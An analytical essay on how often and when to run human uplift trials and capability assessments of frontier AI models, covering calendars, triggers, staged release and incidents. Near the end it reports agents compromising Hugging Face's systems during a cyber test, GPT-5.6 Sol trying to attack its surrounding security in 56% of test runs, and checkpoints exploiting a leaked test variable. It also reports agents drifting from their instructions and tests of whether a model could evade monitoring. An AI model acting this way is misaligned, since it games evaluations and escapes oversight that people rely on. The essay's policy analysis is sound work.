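Random selection would help with a different problem, which is that a fixed trigger gives developers a reason to stop just below it. If the trigger is 4x, a developer can be sure of avoiding a study by stopping at 3.9x. If each minor update instead had a 20% chance of being selected for a full study, a developer making ten updates a year would run about two extra studies, which would cost $3.8 million if each were as expensive as the Active Site trial. The chance that none of five consecutive updates would be selected is 33%, and for ten it is 11%. Those odds are too high for random selection to replace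 the other remedies, but the studies' results would gradually show how far the automated tests can be trusted.

A randomly selected study should compare people using the updated model with people who have no AI, or with people using the last model studied. The previous release would usually be too similar to the updated model for a useful comparison.

Someone outside the company should make the draw, and only after the developer has finished the update. Otherwise the developer could save its riskier changes for updates it knew nobody would study.

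## Is a fixed calendar better than a capability trigger?

A fixed calendar is better for laboratory trials, because they take months to prepare and can't start on the day a benchmark score jumps. A capability trigger is better for quicker work, such as automated tests, expert red-teaming or a written trial with a few dozen people.

The main advantage of a fixed calendar is that it needs no measure of progress, so a study due in October runs then whatever the benchmarks show. A trigger such as a 4x gain in effective compute is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it, and those tests can saturate or miss a narrow skill.

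A developer also can't avoid a scheduled study by calling its updates minor, but it could release a model just after the date when researchers choose which models to test. According to Epoch AI's release dates, a trial that fixed its models on 16 April 2026 would have missed GPT-5.5 Pro, which set a new record on Epoch's index a week later. Timing a release this way is less useful if an outside organisation runs the trial and can move the date by a few weeks.

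A fixed calendar also helps study teams, because they can book a laboratory, recruit volunteers and keep experienced staff between trials. With a trigger, a team might wait most of a year for work and then have to run two studies at once. A study can also be useful without coinciding with a launch. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that regulators and designers don't currently need uplift studies to give a single "go/no-go" answer.

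### Studies that come too early or too late

A fixed calendar sometimes makes a study due when little has changed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model in Epoch AI's data beat it until almost a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher on Epoch's general capability index. A trial in September 2023 would have tested the same best model as one in March. It might still have shown whether people had become better at using the model, but that would have been a modest result for a year's work.

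Missing a sudden advance is more dangerous. Suppose a six-monthly calendar had started with the release of OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025. The highest score on the index rose by 3.2 points in the first six months and by 8.3 in the next six, with most of the second rise coming in the first two months of that period. The calendar would have scheduled the same number of studies in both periods.

Waiting for the next scheduled trial causes less delay than it may seem, though. If trials run every six months and an advance is equally likely at any point between them, the next trial starts three months after the advance on average, and six months at most. A triggered trial would avoid that wait only if a trained team and a laboratory were already available. If assembling them takes more than three months, the trigger is no faster on average than the calendar.

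### Why Anthropic gave up its three-month schedule

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence on how short the interval can be. Its first policy called for tests every three months as well as after every 4x gain in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because, according to the policy's change log, the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

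This is one company's account of its own work, but it is consistent with another disclosure Anthropic made that month, that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. A team that has to start its next round of tests as soon as it finishes the last one has little time to fix such problems. The schedule didn't require human trials, so the program could consist mostly of automated tests. If three months was too short for that, it is far too short for a new laboratory trial each time.

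*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 policy, described the new wording as weaker than the original and objected to a promise to test "routinely". It called for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Someone replying on the company's behalf said that the policy already contained that commitment. The reply seems right about the six months, but the critic had a point about the wording, because a calendar loses its main advantage if readers can't tell whether the date is binding.

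Progress also sped up, so doubling the interval from three months to six more than doubled the progress models could make between tests. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At those rates, models gained about 2 points in three months at the old pace and 7.5 in six months at the new one. Anthropic couldn't have known this in October 2024, because the acceleration had barely begun, but a calendar set for one pace of progress may be much too slow a year later.

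Anthropic aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards, but it still has to balance thoroughness against speed. It says it allowed up to 30 days between a report's coverage date and its publication so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent changes at short notice.

### Trials twice a year

In a February 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes taking large trials out of the release schedule. Developers would still run automated tests on each new model. The large trials, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, would each cover several models and show whether the automated tests were measuring the right things.

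Suppose three models in a trial score 50, 65 and 80 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and only people using the highest-scoring model do clearly better than the control group. A developer whose next model scores 85 has good reason to expect uplift and can act without waiting for another trial. If instead the lowest-scoring model helps people most, the test is a poor guide to uplift and researchers should replace it.

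This only works if each model has its own group of participants. With 76 people per group, three models and a control group would need 304 people, twice as many as the Active Site trial. If participants could switch freely between models, as they could in that trial, the researchers would get one comparison instead of three. With only one comparison per trial, two trials a year would take a long time to show which benchmarks predict uplift.

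Researchers also need not study the same question in every trial. Righetti wants them to start piloting studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, which will be much harder to run than studies of novices. With two trials a year, alternating between novices and experts would be sensible, although researchers would then study each group only once a year.

The proposal has drawn few published responses. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* republished it without adding a plan to carry it out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had described a similar division of labour ten months earlier, with expert-led "deep dives" checking the automated tests, but it gave no dates for the deep dives.

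### A trial that keeps recruiting

Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for a period when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants as new models appear, and each new participant would join either the control group or a group using a current model. Researchers could add a new model within days of its release, without designing another study.

Even so, the results would take about 23 weeks if ten people joined each week, half of them in the control group, and each worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, as participants did in the Active Site trial. Recruiting 76 people for each group would take just over 15 of those weeks. The laboratory would need room for about 80 people at a time, and 520 would take part over a year, compared with about 300 in two trials the size of Active Site's.

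If a new model replaced the old one every ten weeks, only 50 people would use each version. That is enough to detect a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%, but not the difference between one model and a slightly better one. A continuous trial is therefore best for detecting large jumps. The researchers would need a stricter standard of proof than in a single trial, because checking the results every month makes a false alarm more likely. They should also compare people using a new model with control participants who joined in the same weeks, since people's familiarity with AI changes over time.

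### Who could run regular trials

Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Pooling makes sense because every developer would learn from the results and no single company would choose the dates. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or more if they added groups for separate models. METR's post calls for permanent centres with experienced teams because skilled staff are scarcer than money.

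Regular trials would need such teams. If each trial takes eight months from choosing the models to publishing the results, and a new one starts every six months, two trials overlap for two months of every cycle, even before counting preparation.

No regular program of this kind appears to have begun in 2026. The closest new institution is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October. It has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the official text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. But its first projects are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and the announcement doesn't mention uplift trials.

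The government also announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which already tests advanced models. (*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) mistakenly gives the sums in euros.) Two trials a year would take less than 3% of the new laboratory's public funding, so Britain could afford them. The companies' contributions would help less, because they are mostly computing credits, access to models and technical support, while a trial mainly needs people and a laboratory.

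### How old the evidence gets

Even with two trials a year, the newest results would usually describe models that were about a year old. Suppose researchers fix the models for one trial on 1 January and publish the results eight months later, on 1 September. They fix the models for the next trial on 1 July and publish on 1 March. Until then, the newest evidence still describes the models of the previous January, so its greatest age is

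8 months + 6 months = 14 months

and its average age is 8 + 3 = 11 months. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates, the frontier would advance in those 14 months by

14 × (14 / 12) ≈ 16 points

which is about the gap between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

The eight-month delay is realistic. The Active Site trial began its laboratory work in June 2025, when the record on the index was 147.5. By the time its results came out in February 2026, the record had risen almost 9 points, to 156.2.

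Index points don't measure uplift, so 16 points of progress might change a trial's result very little or a great deal. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts gives some idea of how much one improvement could matter. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before they could assemble them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 participants with AI used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

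Suppose a newer model had given the right answer to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows how a newer model could make a 2025 result badly out of date by fixing one kind of mistake.

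An eight-month delay also leaves little time to prepare for models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar in biology, a downloadable model could match a closed one before researchers had published the results of a trial of the closed model.

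The best remedy is to shorten the delay. Reducing it from eight months to three would cut the greatest age from 14 months to 9 without adding trials. Starting trials every three months instead of six would cut the greatest age only to 11 months and would double the number of trials. The shorter delay may be feasible, because the Active Site participants finished in August, nearly six months before publication. In future trials, researchers could give the main results to developers and governments within a few weeks and publish the full analysis later.

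### When progress speeds up

Recent progress has been about twice as fast as the 14-point-a-year trend. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and by November the record had reached 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. That is a gain of 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 a year.

Five months is too short to establish a new trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from before September, gave 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so a record of 174 was just within the expected range. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, and METR estimated that AI was nearly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Both findings also suggest that progress is speeding up. METR's estimate is a reason to plan for a faster pace, but not to double the 14-point trend, because that trend already includes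 some help from AI.

The table shows how far the frontier would move with an eight-month delay and a new trial every six months.

| Pace of progress | Advance by the time results arrive (8 months) | Advance just before the next results (14 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (models before reasoning) | 4 points | 7 points |
| 14 points a year (trend since September 2024) | 9 points | 16 points |
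| 28 points a year (June to November 2026) | 19 points | 33 points |

At 28 points a year, the frontier would advance by 19 points during the eight-month delay alone, so even starting a new trial every week wouldn't restore the 16-point limit.

A capability trigger would also become hard to comply with. At 28 points a year, a 7-point trigger would fire every three months instead of every six, and Anthropic found three months too short even without human trials. The developer could raise the trigger to 14 points, but that would allow twice as much progress between studies.

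### Whichever comes first

A mixed rule requires a new assessment after a set time or a set gain in capability, whichever comes first. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, set the thresholds at a 4x gain or six months of accumulated improvements. The table applies three rules to the best models in Epoch AI's data, starting from o3 in April 2025.

| Rule | First assessment | Second assessment |
|---|---|---|
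| Every six months | 16 October 2025, after a gain of 3.2 points | 16 April 2026, after a further 8.3 points |
| Every 7-point gain | 11 December 2025, after 8.0 points | 9 June 2026, after a further 7.4 points |
| Whichever comes first | 16 October 2025, after 3.2 points | 5 March 2026, after a further 8.3 points |

The calendar part would have prompted the first assessment in October, when the measured gain was still small, whereas the capability trigger alone would not have prompted one until December. If models had improved in some way the index didn't capture, such as at troubleshooting laboratory work, the October assessment might have detected it. The capability part would have brought the second assessment forward by six weeks, because GPT-5.4 Pro took the total gain past 7 points in March.

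A capability trigger protects against sudden advances that the tests can detect. Combining it with a fixed calendar also protects against mistakes in the tests and improvements that nobody counted. A large gain in one narrow skill can still escape both for a while if it comes just after a scheduled assessment.

The International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments, had to add faster updates to its yearly schedule. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October, its leaders had decided that a yearly report couldn't keep up and published the first of several shorter updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study in which the longest software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August. The shorter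 updates made the report more current without requiring researchers to rewrite all of it.

Uplift studies could work the same way. The laboratory trials would stay on a fixed schedule, and a capability trigger would call for a faster assessment within days or weeks. Anthropic's current policy already combines regular reports with extra analyses in roughly this way, though it doesn't require a human trial for either.

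The rule should also specify whether an early assessment resets the calendar. Resetting it is reasonable if the early assessment was as thorough as the scheduled one. But if a developer could postpone a laboratory trial by six months each time it ran automated tests, it might never run the trial.

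## Should the study come before release or after, and what should reopen it?

A large uplift study can wait until after release if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer plans to let anyone download the weights, the study should come first, because nobody can take them back. Some dangers need attention even earlier, because a model that can break into well-defended computers by itself could do harm during training.

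### During training, before release or after it

Testing a checkpoint during training is early enough to influence almost anything, including the training itself, the security around the weights and the release plans. But the checkpoint may differ a good deal from the model people eventually use. This matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a checkpoint without safeguards helps novices a lot, the finished model probably could too, but later training might make a model useful to novices even if the checkpoint wasn't.

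Testing checkpoints can also expose faults in the tests. In one biology test, OpenAI gave models sets of five proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without revealing that exactly one would. Some checkpoints inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

A test on the finished model comes closest to what people will use. The developer can still delay the release, restrict access or add safeguards, but it usually has little time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faces the same deadlines. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing:

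- Light tests are automated and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as some expert red-teaming, and also take one to two weeks. The institute uses them when light tests suggest a relevant gain over the previous best models.
- Elevated tests take several weeks and can include an uplift study. They are for significant jumps in capability or worrying results from the standard tests.

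The institute called these tiers a work in progress and didn't yet know how well the lighter tests could substitute for the heavier ones. Even short tests don't always fit into the time available. When UK AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, it couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent, according to OpenAI.

A study run after release can take as long as it needs. It may also be more accurate. Luca Righetti warns in METR's post on the Active Site trial that a study may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because outside programmers can take months to build useful tools around a model and many people are slow to learn how to use it. But the public has access to the model in the meantime.

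| When | What the developer learns | What it can still change | How far the tested version may differ from the one in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a checkpoint | Early signs of a dangerous skill | Training, security and release plans | Possibly a lot, because training continues |
| On the finished model, before release | What this version can do, mostly from quick tests | Release date, access and safeguards | Little, unless the developer makes late changes |
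| After release | What people can do with practice and better tools | For a closed model, safeguards and access; for downloaded weights, almost nothing | Little at first, then more as the developer updates the model |

A developer can run a human trial on an earlier snapshot and automated tests on the final version, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That is probably the best a developer can do for a major release without delaying it for months.

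### When a study after release is good enough

Righetti's proposal to run regular trials outside the release schedule depends on releases being at least partly reversible. If a trial finds that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can still add them. Until it does, the risk is higher than it should be, but Righetti thinks a few months of this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

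METR also says in its post that the argument doesn't apply when the developer can't roll back the release, when the possible harm between trials is intolerable, or when the next trial is too far away.

Even a closed release is only partly reversible, because tightening a filter stops the model from giving more help but doesn't take back the help it has already given. For example, someone who has saved a corrected laboratory protocol still has it.

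The forecasts that accompanied the Active Site trial give a rough idea of the stakes. Clear evidence of a large uplift would have raised the forecasters' estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose a single unguarded model accounted for that whole increase and its developer needed eight months to find out. The extra risk would be

0.4 percentage points × (8 / 12) ≈ 0.27 percentage points

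or about 1 in 375. That seems far too high a price for waiting. If safeguards already in place removed 90% of the extra risk, it would be about 1 in 3,750. The forecast was about AI in general, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that studying a model after release is much easier to defend when the developer has strong safeguards from the first day.

The developer also needs to have any stronger safeguards ready before the study ends. Righetti notes that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts building them only after the study finds uplift would add those months to the period of exposure.

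### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and change. The developer can't withdraw it or see what people do with it. Users can also retrain it to answer dangerous requests that the developer trained it to refuse. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo even techniques meant to resist tampering.

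An attacker doesn't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove them and share the result with everyone else. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework together. It recommends setting lower danger thresholds for open-weight models and judging a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into with further training.

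In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), this improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but on average it remained below OpenAI's closed model o3. The researchers concluded that the release might add some new biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier. An uplift study of an open-weight model should likewise give participants a version fine-tuned this way, since the original may greatly understate what people could eventually do with it.

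Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again after a material change in a model's training, tools or method of release. A change in release is easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model it had offered through its own website, the old assessment may have relied on filters that no longer provide protection.

In 2026, governments tested some of these models very late. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is dated 8 July, too late for its findings to affect the release. CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and that it never refused to continue in ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Z.ai had reported no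 results of its own on cyber abilities or safeguards.

Moonshot AI left a little more time to test Kimi K3, releasing the model on 16 July without its weights, which it planned to publish by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK and US government institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. This was useful to know while Moonshot could still change its plans, but the overall cyber estimate came from a single benchmark, and the institutes didn't test biology.

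According to Tse and colleagues' framework, Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model, then gave more users access through its own service, and released the weights only after the safety tests were complete.

Neither government assessment measured uplift in people, and a few weeks would have been too short for a laboratory trial. A staged release could allow time for one. The developer could host the model with strong safeguards for several months while it runs the trial, then publish the weights only if the result is acceptable. This would be a real sacrifice for a company that competes by being open, and holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available to download, so a staged release makes sense only for models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lighter checks for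 models well below it.

A more basic objection is that no study can give the assurance an irreversible decision seems to need. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right, but a large trial can still rule out a large uplift for the kind of people it tested. Zhang wants evaluators to specify beforehand what skills, organisation, equipment, money and time an attacker would have, which would at least make clear who the result applies to.

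### Dangers that begin before release

OpenAI's Astra shows why some thresholds matter before anyone outside the company can use a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

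A model like that could be dangerous even without a malicious customer, because it could attack other computers during its own training or testing. OpenAI had recently seen something similar, though Astra wasn't involved. Agents taking a cyber test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer:

- It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, a significant number of these jobs were still waiting.
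- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face incident, and according to a later post, the two-week pause followed the incident. The new precautions included a monitoring system that OpenAI estimated used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored.

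By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protections.

An uplift study would not have helped here, because the threshold is about what the model can do by itself. An eight-week trial that began on 7 August would also have ended a month after the release.

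Thresholds for helping novices make biological weapons are different, because the danger comes mainly from outsiders. Until release, the developer's main task is to stop anyone from stealing the weights. Google's framework reflects this by requiring security for the weights of a model that has reached a misuse threshold, but safeguards against misuse only when people outside the company get access. Because Google also classes cyberattacks as misuse, its cyber threshold alone wouldn't require those safeguards for a model like Astra inside the company, although its separate rules on misaligned models might.

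### What can raise uplift without new weights

A developer may also need to reassess a model after release, even without further training. In an early account, UK AISI said it would ideally test a system when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer makes a significant change to a released system, and when outside developments let users get more out of it. It didn't specify how large a change would count as significant. In its first year, the institute had mostly picked models it expected to match or beat the best available, based partly on the amount of computation used in training.

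Several changes could matter for uplift:

- **New tools.** Web search or laboratory software may let a model do what it could previously only describe.
- **Fine-tuning access.** Customers who can train a hosted model on their own examples may improve a dangerous skill or weaken its refusals.
- **Longer context.** A model that can read more text at once could work from a novice's complete laboratory notes instead of a short summary.
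- **Outsiders' techniques.** Researchers and hobbyists find better prompts, build better software for agents and discover ways around safeguards.
- **Weaker safeguards.** A developer may loosen a filter because it blocks too many legitimate scientists.
- **More skilled users.** People learn what to ask, when to upload a photograph and when to distrust an answer.

There is little good evidence on how large these gains are. In one example from CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 averaged about 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems with a short prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the prompt, its scores were 5–10% lower, so it gave roughly three to five times as many wrong answers. Some of the drop may reflect wrongly formatted answers rather than worse mathematics, and the result doesn't show how much a better prompt would help a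 novice in a laboratory.

Astra's biology results give an upper limit on what weaker safeguards might add to the model's scores. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored 48% when refusals counted as failures and 63% when they counted as successes. Removing every refusal could therefore add at most 15 points on that test. On a test of published protocols, the difference was 4 points.

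In an older example, from July 2025, ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on hard literature questions. OpenAI had given it new tools and trained it differently, so the cause of the gain is unclear, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

None of these figures measures uplift in people, so a developer shouldn't start a large trial every time one of these changes occurs. It should first repeat its automated tests with the new tool, prompt or filter, and study further if the scores rise noticeably or the change removes an obstacle that had stopped novices. The exception is users' growing skill, which a test without people can't detect, and this is another reason to run trials regularly.

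OpenAI had to make such a decision about dots, its always-on agents, which use Astra but can work for long periods without supervision. It ran new tests of whether they stayed within their instructions. When it raised the number of intervening tasks from five to ten, the share of samples with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, so a change of setting can matter even when the weights stay the same. For dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, however, the appendix on dots refers readers to OpenAI's results for Astra. That is reasonable in cybersecurity, where Astra was already at the highest level, but less convincing in biology, where Astra was one level lower and an agent that can work on a problem for days might help an expert more than a chatbot would.

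### When misuse reports should reopen an assessment

Reports of misuse and other incidents can also show that an assessment was wrong. Under Google's framework, the company may revise its risk assessment or safeguards based on what it learns from incidents after release. If it materially changes its written case that a model is safe, the internal body that approves such cases must review it.

If someone gets past a filter, the developer should test the safeguards but doesn't need a new uplift study, because a good one will have used a version of the model without safeguards. But if the developer had put off its study because it trusted those safeguards, it should run the study sooner. If a novice gets much further with a model than participants did in a trial, the estimate of uplift itself is in doubt.

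Many reports will be less clear. For example, the apparent weapons attempts that California's governor cited show only that someone tried. To learn whether the model helped, investigators would need to compare its answers with what the person already knew and could have found elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can read the conversations. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models and for modified copies on public websites, though they acknowledge that this leaves large gaps.

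A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. If a developer detects 20% of attempts, it has a 33% chance of detecting none of five attempts. The chance of missing them all is probably much higher for a downloaded model.

Incidents can also lead to better tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. It learned something important about Sol even though the model had not changed.
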